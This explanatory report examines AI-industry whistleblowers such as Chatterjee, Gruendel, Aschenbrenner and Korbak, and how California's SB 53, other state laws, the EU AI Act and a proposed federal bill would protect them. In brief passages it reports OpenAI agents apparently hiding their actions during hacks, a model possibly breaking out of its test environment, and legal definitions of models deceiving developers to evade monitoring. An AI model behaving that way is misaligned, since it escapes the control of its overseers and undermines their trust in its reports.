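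Google says it has used AlphaChip to design its own chips, which shows that the software is useful but not that it beats the alternatives. In September 2023 *Nature* warned readers that the paper's performance claims "have been called into question", as Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reported. The journal also withdrew a favourable commentary by Kahng, who had changed his mind. A year later it removed the warning without explanation and published an addendum with more details of the method, and it has not retracted the paper.

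### Could a misleading paper be fraud?

Exaggerating a scientific result isn't normally illegal, so to win under section 1102.5, Chatterjee needed to connect the paper to a law he reasonably believed Google was breaking. He chose fraud, and his complaint describes three possible victims or forms of it.

The first was a chip-design software company, which the complaint calls Company S. Google was negotiating a cloud-computing deal worth about $120 million with the company. Chatterjee feared that Company S would sign because it thought Google had a revolutionary technology. His evidence included a September 2020 email in which Anna Goldie, one of the project's leaders, said she preferred to tell the company that Morpheus "compared favorably" with its tool.

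This was the most promising part of his theory because it concerned a particular customer and sum of money. But the email is less damning than it appears in the complaint. Goldie was endorsing wording that Chatterjee's own manager, Anand Babu, had proposed earlier, and she also wrote that it was safest not to make claims the team had no evidence for. Chatterjee later told Google's chief executive that he and Babu had shared the gist of their findings with Company S, with the team's agreement. If so, Company S may never have been deceived. He could still have had a protected claim, since the law covers a reasonable but mistaken belief and protects employees who refuse to take part in lawbreaking.

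Chatterjee also argued that the paper could mislead investors about the value of Alphabet, Google's parent company. This would be hard to prove, because Alphabet is so large that one research paper may not have affected its share price. Finally, he argued that Google had broken promises to shareholders in its AI principles and code of conduct, including one to "uphold high standards of scientific excellence". US courts often treat promises like this as too vague for an investor to rely on.

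### From the warning to the settlement

In November 2020 Chatterjee sent senior managers a memo disputing the claims about Morpheus, and in the emails that followed he wrote of "potential fraud". Some of the managers took his side. Eli Collins, a vice president, saw him as "a skeptical researcher rationally worried about the negative consequences" of overselling to a partner. Megan Kacholia, who that same month told Gebru to retract her paper, agreed with Collins. But Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, accused Chatterjee of undermining colleagues behind their backs.

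Five months later Collins, who had defended Chatterjee, gave him a written warning. It cited an "unprofessional tone and manner" and "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct", lowered Chatterjee's performance rating and ruled out a promotion that year. The warning also accused him of calling the project a "train wreck" and a "tire fire", which he denies. He says the investigators never asked him about those phrases or the substance of his fraud concerns.

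Chatterjee and three colleagues then wrote a paper of their own, with help from outside scientists. On 23 March 2022 a Google committee refused to let them publish it. Chatterjee replied that he would take the matter to the chief executive and Alphabet's board, and Google fired him. The complaint dates the firing to 23 May, but he had already sued by then, so the correct date is evidently 23 March.

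Chatterjee had an unusually strong case that his accusations of fraud led to his dismissal. Most dismissed insiders can point only to suspicious timing, but Google's own warning listed the accusations among the things he had done wrong. His lawyers also wrote that Google had "admitted" in a court declaration to firing him for raising concerns about fraud. Google disputed that description, calling the accusations baseless. The main dispute was therefore whether the accusations were legally protected, which depended on whether he had reasonable grounds for alleging fraud or was using the word to attack colleagues' work.

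Google could also have argued that it punished him for how he raised his concerns rather than for the concerns themselves. Goldie and the project's other leader, Azalia Mirhoseini, called his complaints a "campaign of misinformation". Making a protected complaint doesn't give an employee the right to harass colleagues, but a company can easily describe persistent complaints as harassment. Because the warning didn't separate his conduct from his concerns, Google would have struggled to show that it would have fired him for his conduct alone.

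A California court tentatively rejected Google's request to dismiss the case in July 2023, The Register (2023) reported, and the case went ahead. The court accepted that Chatterjee had adequately alleged retaliation for refusing to take part in conduct he believed was illegal, but it did not find that Google had retaliated or committed fraud. In May 2024 the two sides told the court they had settled. They do not appear to have published the terms, and a settlement is not an admission by either side.

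### Gruendel and the humanoid robots

Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, which builds general-purpose humanoid robots. He sued in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. His statements about the robots and his dismissal are allegations.

Gruendel says in the lawsuit that tests of a robot model called F.02 measured impacts with more than twice the force needed to break an adult's skull (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). Gruendel also says that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a stainless-steel refrigerator door. Reports give its depth as either a quarter or three-quarters of an inch.

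If Gruendel has described the tests accurately, they show how much force Figure's robot could exert but not how likely it was to hit anyone. Many industrial robots could kill a person, and factories commonly keep people away from them with fences and automatic shut-offs. A robot intended for homes would work next to children and pets, so the important question is whether Figure had safeguards that reliably limited the force. Gruendel says the company dismissed several of his proposals for reducing the risk because it wanted to reach the market quickly (Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025)).

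He says that he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, and that Figure fired him in September 2025. His lawyers say the firing came days after his "most direct and documented safety complaints" (Newsio, 2025). He also accuses the company of weakening a safety plan he had presented to investors before they invested. Figure raised funds at a $39 billion valuation in September 2025.

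Figure told CNBC that it had fired Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court. According to his lawsuit, Figure told him at the time that the reason was a change in business direction. If that is true, the difference could help him, because judges and juries often treat a changing explanation as a sign of pretext. But managers sometimes give a departing employee a gentler reason than the real one. His performance reviews from before September would be better evidence than either statement.

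Gruendel may find it easier than Chatterjee to show that he did something the law protects. A separate California law forbids employers to punish staff for complaining about unsafe working conditions, and Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* notes that Gruendel's warnings covered Figure's own employees as well as future customers. His claim about the weakening of the investors' safety plan depends on a theory of fraud much like Chatterjee's, but it has the advantage of involving particular investors and a particular document. It is less certain that his warnings led to his dismissal, because timing is weak evidence when warning executives is part of the job, as it was for Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI.

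Another engineer, Devin Kim, sued Elon Musk's xAI in June 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported his claim that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to brief its leaders on safety concerns about its Grok chatbot. He says he had repeatedly complained that xAI was failing to prioritise safety. Even if that criticism is fair, it may not count as a report of lawbreaking, so he could struggle with the first step unless he named a more specific violation. He now runs a think tank on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

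### Why few cases reach judgment

Many disputes go to private arbitration instead of court, and filing a second lawsuit does not avoid arbitration. In *Bratt vs Uber Technologies Inc* (Mangione, 2023), a California judge tentatively dismissed a wrongful-termination lawsuit because another court had already sent the same claims to arbitration. In 2019, after staff protests, Google stopped requiring its employees to arbitrate disputes, which may be one reason so many of the public cases involve Google.

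Companies and employees also have good reasons to settle. The company avoids discovery and the risk of a large award, while the employee gets money sooner and without the risk of losing. In 2021, Google privately settled with an engineer who, according to US labour officials, had been fired for workplace activism (Eidelson, 2021, *Google settles with employee who said he was fired over activism*). In 2024, it settled with a former managing director who had alleged harassment and retaliation, again on undisclosed terms (Bloomberg Law, 2024, *Google Settles White Male Ex-Executive’s Bias, Harassment Suit*). After a settlement, the public usually has only the complaint, which presents the employee's side.

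Cost deters other people from suing. A California court can order an employer to pay the employee's lawyers under section 1102.5, but only if the employee wins. Lawyers who work for a share of the award prefer clients with large losses, and an AI engineer who quickly finds another well-paid job may have little lost salary to claim. Lost equity could be worth far more, but shares in a private company are hard to value.

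Insiders whose cases reach a judgment may lose. In March 2026 a London tribunal dismissed a senior Google employee's claim that the company had made her redundant for reporting a manager's behaviour, according to HRKatha's *Google wins tribunal case as whistleblower retaliation claim is dismissed* (2026). Rowe won, but she sued in 2019 and didn't get a verdict until 2023. The jury awarded her $150,000 for emotional distress, $1 million in punitive damages and nothing for lost pay, and Google then tried to overturn the result.

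## Would current law have protected these people?

Current law would mostly not have protected these people. In December 2026, US law protects some AI employees who report a suspected violation, or a sufficiently serious danger, to the government or to someone senior in the company. It offers little or no protection to people who go to a newspaper, the public or an outside evaluator, as Suchir Balaji, Jacob Coxon and Tomek Korbak did. Of the five people discussed below, Leopold Aschenbrenner would have the best claim today, because he sent his memo to OpenAI's board. A bill in Congress would strengthen his position and Shane Jones's but still not cover the other three.

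### What SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true but doesn't have to be right.

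A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
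- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition sets a high bar. The cyberattacks in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical example would do tens of millions of dollars of damage, so an employee who reported that danger would qualify only if the attacks might also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, which would rule out much of what Alex Turner feared from Google's Pentagon contract.

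SB 53 protects few employees. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and some thefts of model weights. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An engineer who trains models and happens to discover a danger probably isn't covered, and the definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The Assembly was still amending the bill on 5 September 2025, 24 days before the governor approved it, according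 to a California Legislature analysis.

Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. A company cannot use a contract to stop them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

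An employee who sues and wins can recover legal fees. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. In deciding whether to do so, the court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. The burden of proof is the same as under California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5.

### Turning a safety concern into a report of lawbreaking

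Section 1102.5 protects employees in any job, but only if they report a suspected violation of law. SB 53 made it more useful to AI staff by creating new legal duties for AI companies. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about their compliance. SB 53 expressly preserves the right of employees it doesn't cover to report such violations under section 1102.5.

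An engineer who discovers that the company skipped a test promised in its framework can report this without predicting any deaths. However, companies write their own frameworks, and if a promise is vague, it is hard to identify conduct that violates it.

In February 2026, for example, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI answered that the safeguards were unnecessary because the model could not act autonomously over long periods. The company had also said that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests. An employee who took the same complaint to the attorney general would have to show reasonable cause to think that OpenAI had violated the law, but would not have to prove that it had.

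### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. An early version protected employees from retaliation, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). The rewritten law appears to have dropped that protection, since none of the ten section titles in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) refers to employees. Members of the public will be able to report critical safety incidents to a new state office.

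New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, is more helpful. It protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer is breaking the law or poses a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2021), and it doesn't require 50 casualties. It also covers former employees and independent contractors, according to JD Supra's *Q. As a New York employer, what do I need to know*. Employees generally have to raise the problem with their employer before going to a public body, though Hogan Lovells notes exceptions, such as when they reasonably expect a supervisor to destroy evidence. But OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so many of their staff probably couldn't rely on the New York law.

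The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* copies California's definition of a covered employee. Its whistleblower rules take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Individuals can't sue under the new law. However, it amends the state's older Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports that a company has violated the AI law, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

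The European Union goes further than any of these states. Article 87 of its AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects workers, former workers and contractors who have reasonable grounds to believe what they report. An employer that dismisses someone for reporting has to prove that it had a reason other than the report. They can report inside the company or to an authority. They can also go public if an authority fails to act in time, usually within three months, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

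Insiders could report many kinds of AI Act violations. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must reduce systemic risks, protect those models from theft, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. But the directive works through the national laws of EU members, so it would protect a researcher in Paris far more than one in San Francisco or London.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

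Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a federal bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and contractors of almost any business, whatever their job. They could report three kinds of problem:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security;
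- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress, or someone in the company with the authority to act. A person who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

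The bill would grant part of what William Saunders requested at the Senate hearing in September 2024, because it covers dangers that break no law. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican at that hearing, is a co-sponsor. But the bill doesn't seem to have come mainly from the testimony. Senator Chuck Grassley's office cited as background his 2024 letter to Sam Altman about OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* also mentions a whistleblower complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission alleging that OpenAI required staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI says it has since corrected its agreements.

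Bullock and Arnold found little industry opposition to the bill in mid-2025, and some later criticism has come from people who want a stronger law. Sayidali and colleagues call it the strongest proposal so far but say it does not address some of the pressures that keep AI employees quiet. Bullock and Arnold, who support the bill, acknowledge it probably would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, or reports of highly speculative future harms. A company might object that the bill is too vague, since a jury could have to decide what counts as an appropriate response to a danger that experts disagree about. However, courts have some experience with the phrase "substantial and specific danger", because federal employees have had similar protection for decades.

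Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee in support of the bill, according to Senator Chuck Grassley's office. PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* shows that the bill was still in committee in July 2026. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had introduced nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which has a better chance of passing. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, and there is no public sign that it has adopted the amendment. If neither bill passes with these protections before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

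Federal legislation could also weaken protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Depending on its wording, it might suspend SB 53's whistleblower rules.

### Jones's letters to regulators

SB 53 would probably not protect Jones if Microsoft fired him today for writing to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Congress. The law covers reports to the FTC, but he did not work on safety, and sexual or violent pictures do not count as a catastrophic risk.

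Jones would have a stronger claim under a law that protects reports of lawbreaking. He told the FTC that Microsoft was marketing its image generator as safe for children while knowing it was not, which might be a deceptive practice under federal consumer law. It is less certain that he reasonably believed Microsoft was breaking the law, since he did not ask the agency to penalise the company. He also appears to have worked in Washington state, so he probably could not use California's section 1102.5, but Washington's courts allow some lawsuits over dismissals that violate public policy.

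The federal bill would remove much of this uncertainty. It would apply in every state, cover violations of any federal law in the deployment of AI, and protect reports to both the FTC and members of Congress. It would not protect him for posting a copy of his FTC letter on LinkedIn.

### Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

Aschenbrenner could plausibly claim to be a covered employee under SB 53 because he worked on the superalignment team. His concern is less certain to qualify, since model theft alone does not count as a catastrophic risk. He would need reasonable cause to believe that a stolen model might, for example, help someone build a biological weapon.

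He might find it easier to allege a violation. OpenAI must now describe in its framework how it secures the weights of unreleased models, and it must follow that description. If its security was as bad as he thought, he could report that it was violating its framework, and section 1102.5 would protect him even if he was not a covered employee. He would have to show that his memo reported this violation, or at least described facts that revealed it.

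The recipient probably qualifies, because both California laws protect reports to a person with authority over the employee, and a board has authority over the whole company. But OpenAI could argue that an individual director does not supervise a researcher.

He would also have to show that the memo contributed to his dismissal, which he could do if a court believed his account of what OpenAI told him. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired him anyway for sending his planning document to outside researchers, an act that none of these laws protects. The federal bill would help him most in showing that the memo's subject was covered, because its definition of a security lapse matches his complaint almost exactly.

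### Balaji's interview with a newspaper

Balaji accused OpenAI of infringing copyright, which violates federal law. Judges have since disagreed about whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, so a court might well find his belief reasonable even if OpenAI eventually wins. The subject of his accusation therefore probably qualifies under section 1102.5 and would qualify under the federal bill, which also covers former employees.

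Neither law would have protected Balaji's interview with the New York Times. The EU directive could protect an interview if the person had gone to an authority first or the public faced imminent danger, but Balaji is not known to have gone to an authority, and copyright infringement is very unlikely to count as an imminent danger. He would have been much safer giving the same information to a government agency or testifying in court. OpenAI is not known to have punished him, so he would have had nothing to sue over in any case.

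### Coxon's posts

Coxon fails most of the tests for protection. He posted on X, and no US whistleblower law discussed here protects a message to the public. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) describes his three years of work as pretraining research, so he was probably not a covered employee. Human extinction would exceed SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties, but he did not describe a particular model or failure that could cause it, so a court might not consider the danger specific.

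Coxon also resigned. An employee who gives up unvested equity by choosing to leave has not suffered retaliation, unless the employer made the job intolerable. Coxon could have had a stronger claim if he had stayed at Anthropic and told the attorney general about a specific broken commitment.

### The OpenAI researchers' contact with an evaluator

Of the people in these cases, Korbak and his colleague Mikita Balesni most clearly count as covered employees, because both worked on detecting misbehaviour by AI models. OpenAI also dismissed them, so they were certainly harmed.

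SB 53 might cover the subject of Korbak's conversation with METR. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their actions during the summer's hacks, which could meet the law's description of a model deceiving its developer. But it is unclear whether Korbak was reporting a danger or a violation, or simply answering technical questions.

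His claim would probably fail because METR is a private organisation and not on any of the lists of recipients. The federal bill would not change this. SB 53 offers a partial way around the problem, because a large developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If OpenAI had promised in its framework to use METR's help and managers then obstructed the investigation, an employee could report the broken promise to the attorney general, but what the employee told METR would still be unprotected.

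Balesni says he discussed his work with managers and board members. Those conversations could count as internal reports if he described a qualifying danger or violation, but he would also have to show that they led to his dismissal. By Jasmine Wang's account, OpenAI said it fired her for accessing an executive's email, so she would first need to identify a protected report she had made.

### Should the law protect more disclosures?

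Supporters of wider protection argue that employees often see a danger long before the government can. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face hack as an example. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who realised beforehand that a model might break out of its test environment and warned a government agency. As Nolan points out, AI companies still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

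Waiting for lawmakers to ban each dangerous practice could take years. Bullock and Arnold compare AI to Napster, a file-sharing service that started in 1999. By the time courts had settled whether Napster was legal, new services were using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court did not rule against those until 2005. Bullock and Arnold also note that the Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012, even though it already has many other sources of information about financial markets.

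The main argument against wider protection is that a disclosure can do harm. It could expose trade secrets to a competitor. Even a sincere warning might reveal an unfixed security flaw or explain how a model helped testers plan a biological attack, and nobody can take such information back once it is public. Broad protection might also encourage employees who expect to be fired for poor work to file a safety complaint first.

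These are good reasons to be careful about public disclosures, but weaker objections to confidential reports to the government. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, and officials must consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. The federal bill protects only "lawful" acts, so it would not excuse someone who broke the law to obtain or pass on documents. Given these limits, there seems little reason to require 50 potential casualties before an employee can safely warn an official.

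Outside evaluators are a harder case because they are private, but a company that invites one in has already trusted it with some secrets. A law could protect truthful answers to that evaluator about the incident it is investigating, and require the evaluator to keep them confidential. This would have helped Korbak if he stayed within the scope of METR's investigation, but it would not protect an employee who sent the same material to a rival. For disclosures to journalists, the EU's approach seems better than a complete ban or unlimited protection, because it lets insiders go public when the authorities have had a chance to act and have not.

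## Does the choice of channel explain what happened to them?

The choice of channel explains only a small part of what happened to these insiders. People who used the same channel had different outcomes, and half of those who lost their jobs are not known to have publicly criticised their employer first. The information they disclosed and whether they had already resigned probably mattered at least as much. There are too few public cases to measure any of this properly.

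The table covers 17 insiders. A dash means that the company did not dismiss the person.

| Insider | Disclosure or argument | First channel | Public channel | Employed when speaking publicly? | Company's stated reason | Outcome for the person | Later evidence or change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, Google, 2020 | Risks of language models; unfair review of her paper | Managers | Twitter, press | No | She resigned | Lost job | Google revised its research review |
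| Mitchell, Google, 2021 | Google's treatment of Gebru | Internal email | Social media | Yes | Moved confidential files | Lost job | No known change |
| Lemoine, Google, 2022 | LaMDA was sentient | Executives | Press, blog | Yes, on leave | Broke data security policies | Lost job | Nearly all experts disagreed |
| Chatterjee, Google, 2022 | Google overstated its chip software | Managers | Lawsuit | No | Disputed; an earlier warning cited "uncredible" fraud claims | Lost job, settled | Later tests mostly supported him |
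| Jones, Microsoft, 2024 | Harmful images from ordinary prompts | Managers | LinkedIn, press | Yes | — | Kept job | Microsoft blocked some prompts |
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Weak security against spies | Managers, board | Podcast | No | Leaked information | Lost job | Known hack partly supports him |
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Restrictive exit terms; distrust of OpenAI | Not known | Press, open letter | No | — | Resigned, kept vested equity | OpenAI dropped the terms |
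| Saunders, OpenAI, 2024 | Staff could steal models | Not known | Open letter, Senate | No | — | Resigned | No public audit |
| Balaji, OpenAI, 2024 | Training broke copyright law | None known | Press, own website | No | — | Left, no known retaliation | Judges disagree |
| Gruendel, Figure AI, 2025 | Robots could injure people | Executives | Lawsuit | No | Poor performance | Lost job, suing | Unresolved |
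| Beiermeister, OpenAI, 2026 | Objections to "adult mode" | Inside the company | None known | Not applicable | Sexual discrimination, which she denies | Lost job | Not known |
| Turner, Google DeepMind, 2026 | Pentagon deal lacked binding limits | Executives | X, own website | Yes on X, no for his essay | — | Resigned | Google signed anyway |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | AI race endangers humanity | None known | X, press | No | — | Resigned, lost unvested equity | Colleagues agreed; no law yet |
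| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | Not public; their later letter defended outside audits | Varied | X, open letter | Yes on X, no for the letter | Mishandled sensitive information | Lost jobs | OpenAI accepted their recommendations |
| Liguori, Google DeepMind, 2026 | Military contracts | Managers | Press | No | — | Resigned | Google eased a lifetime gag clause |

Ten of the 17 lost their jobs, counting Gebru, who Google says resigned. Six left by choice, and only Jones stayed. No official finding links Balaji's death to his speaking out, so the table does not list it as a result.

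Public criticism alone does not seem to explain who lost their jobs. Five of the ten who did, Gebru, Chatterjee, Aschenbrenner, Gruendel and Beiermeister, are not known to have spoken publicly beforehand. Mitchell, Lemoine and the three OpenAI researchers had, though Balesni and Wang had posted more about AI in general than about their employer. Jones and Turner also criticised their companies publicly while working there, and their companies did not dismiss them.

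The channel that insiders used first explains even less, because it hardly varies. At least ten of the 17 first raised their concerns with managers, executives or the board. Seven of those ten lost their jobs, two resigned and one stayed. The outcomes match the employer and the year more closely. All four Google insiders from 2020 to 2022 lost their jobs, while the two from 2026 resigned.

### Two employees who approached legislators

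Jones and Lemoine both went to legislators and the press while still employed. O'Brien reported that Jones even told the Associated Press he considered himself a whistleblower. Microsoft kept Jones, but Google fired Lemoine.

The most likely explanation is what each man shared. Jones's pictures came from a product anyone could use. Lemoine published a confidential document and let outsiders try a system Google had not released. They also reacted differently when their employers objected. Jones deleted his LinkedIn post, while Lemoine sent a last message about LaMDA to 200 colleagues. Jones may also have helped himself by placing the "core issue" in OpenAI's model and not in anything Microsoft had built.

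This doesn't show that legislators are a safe channel. Google suspended Lemoine the day after he gave documents to a senator's office, and Microsoft might have been less patient if Jones had sent Congress internal files. A better test would be an employee who gave legislators confidential evidence of a serious fault that others could reproduce, which neither man did.

### Sharing material outside OpenAI

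OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of leaking in 2024, and in 2026 it accused Korbak, Balesni and Wang of mishandling sensitive information. All four lost their jobs, so this comparison suggests a larger role for the choice of channel than the first one does.

However, they did not all use the same channel. Aschenbrenner asked three outside researchers of his own choosing for comments. NDTV's *The former employee was questioned by a lawyer about his views* quotes him as saying, "That's the leak." Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in. When a congressman asked about the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI pointed to METR's assessment, as Casar noted in a follow-up letter. If Korbak's account is right, an employee can lose their job over how they communicate with an evaluator, even one the company invited.

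Wang fits the comparison worst, because there is no public evidence that she sent anything to an outsider. "Mishandling sensitive information" could describe very different kinds of conduct.

Wang wrote that the three were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances", Forlini reported. Four dismissals on similar grounds could mean that OpenAI uses its confidentiality rules against critics, but they could equally mean that it enforces those rules consistently. If, as Aschenbrenner says, his colleagues often shared safety ideas with outside researchers, most people who used this channel were not dismissed, and something else must explain why he was. That could be the earlier warning over his memo to the board. For the three researchers, it could be their public posts, the particular material they shared, or misconduct that OpenAI has not described.

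### Resigning before publishing

Coxon and Turner resigned before giving their full accounts, and there is no public sign that Anthropic or Google acted against them. The same is true of the other four people in the table who left by choice, apart from OpenAI's threat to Kokotajlo's equity, which it later dropped.

This is the most consistent pattern in the table, but it is partly true by definition. The companies could still have sued, though neither man made that easy. Coxon published mostly opinion. Turner revealed much more about events inside his company but withheld most of what executives had told him privately.

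When employees resign, their losses also result from their own decision rather than the company's. Coxon gave up his unvested equity. Turner, who said he "couldn't stay in good conscience" (Kanchwala, 2026, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*), had no job when he published his essay. Neither loss would count as retaliation, though both were sacrifices made to speak freely.

Turner spent two months raising his concerns internally, while Coxon is not known to have tried that. Using internal channels first seems to make little difference to how the company later treats someone who has decided to resign anyway.

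### Who is missing from the table

A table of public disputes can make a safe channel look dangerous. Suppose 1,000 employees raise concerns with their managers and five lose their jobs, while ten go to the press and five lose theirs. The risk is 0.5% in the first group and 50% in the second. But if outsiders hear only about those who lost their jobs, they will see five from each group and conclude that the two channels are equally risky.

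These numbers are invented, but the problem is real. An employee whose manager fixes the fault has no reason to tell a journalist. Other people speak publicly and no dispute follows. Stanciuc reported, for example, that Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon while working at Anthropic. He is not in the table, and neither are the 394 OpenAI employees who signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, most of whom presumably kept their jobs. Including them would make the ten dismissals a much smaller share of the total.

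Leaving out the people who never spoke creates the opposite error. If a company frightened all its staff into silence, it would have no public disputes and would look tolerant. Its employees would not appear in any count of whistleblowers, even though they might face the greatest risk.

The insiders also differed in ways that may matter more than the channel. Gebru and Mitchell led a team and had clashed with management before, whereas Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. Jones complained about pictures that any reporter could reproduce, while Beiermeister complained about a product that had not yet launched. Seventeen people are too few to control for all these differences. The column of stated reasons also records only what companies said, which may not be why they acted.

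### A comparison with corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales avoided part of this problem in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) by starting with frauds instead of whistleblowers. They took 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004, kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed cases that looked frivolous, such as those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to work out who had first brought it to light.

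Employees exposed 17% of the frauds that the company's own management or board did not reveal. In 10 of the 27 employee cases examined in detail, the whistleblower stayed unnamed. Of the named employees, 82% said they were fired, quit under duress, or had their duties changed significantly.

The 82% figure is less solid than it sounds, because it represents 14 of 17 cases and one executive, Donald McLendon, appears in more than one of them. The 14 also include Weston Smith, a HealthSouth vice president who was sentenced to 27 months in prison, and Carl Vogel, who resigned as chief executive of ICG and was running another company within a year. Few people would equate their experiences with those of an engineer who lost a job for telling the truth. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, a later and much larger study, tracks up to 1,168 whistleblowers through lawsuits, a professional networking site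 and background checks. But everyone in it had sued under a law against defrauding the government, so it also misses people who reported a problem quietly.

Of the 17 AI insiders, 59% lost their jobs. Excluding the six who chose to leave, ten of 11 did. Neither figure estimates the risk an AI employee takes by raising a concern, because both, like the 82%, cover only people whose disputes became public.

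The fraud study shows that losing a job after exposing wrongdoing is common well beyond AI, but it applies only partly to the AI cases. Dyck and colleagues studied alleged lawbreaking that cost investors money, while many of the AI disclosures concerned lawful conduct or future harm. They also counted only the person who set off the scandal. Sherron Watkins was not the Enron whistleblower under that rule, because the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* had already raised the alarm. Balaji would not count either, because he relied on published evidence.

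Some fraud whistleblowers also had a financial reason to speak that AI insiders mostly lack, because there is no comparable reward for reporting that a model is hard to control. A US law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim 15–30% of the money recovered. In healthcare, where such claims are common, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Three successful claims in the sample brought the whistleblowers an average of $46.7 million.

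On the other hand, AI researchers may find it easier to get another job. After James Bingham exposed fraud at Xerox, his lawyer said Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again". Jan Leike joined Anthropic the same month he resigned from OpenAI, and OpenAI's safety team approached Turner after he left Google. Both were well known, though, and demand for AI researchers could fall.

In 2002 the Sarbanes–Oxley Act gave corporate whistleblowers new protection against dismissal. Employees exposed 18% of the frauds in the study's sample before the act and 13% afterwards. The later figure is based on only five cases, too few to show that the law discouraged whistleblowing, and there is no sign that the law encouraged it. The researchers suggest that keeping a job is a small reward if colleagues shun you and promotions stop. California's SB 53 could have the same problem, even with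 the employees it clearly covers.

### Which disclosures led to a specific change?

How much an insider suffers doesn't necessarily match how much they change. Lemoine lost his job without persuading Google, while Jones kept his and got several prompts blocked.

The clearest changes followed complaints about a fault that the company could fix. Jones's prompts were blocked, OpenAI promised not to enforce its exit agreements after the terms became public, and Google stopped holding former UK staff to its contractual lifetime ban on criticism. Google also changed its research review.

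All these fixes were cheap and followed publicity. Microsoft blocked Jones's prompts only after the news coverage, according to The Decoder (2024), and it refused to withdraw the product, which would have cost more.

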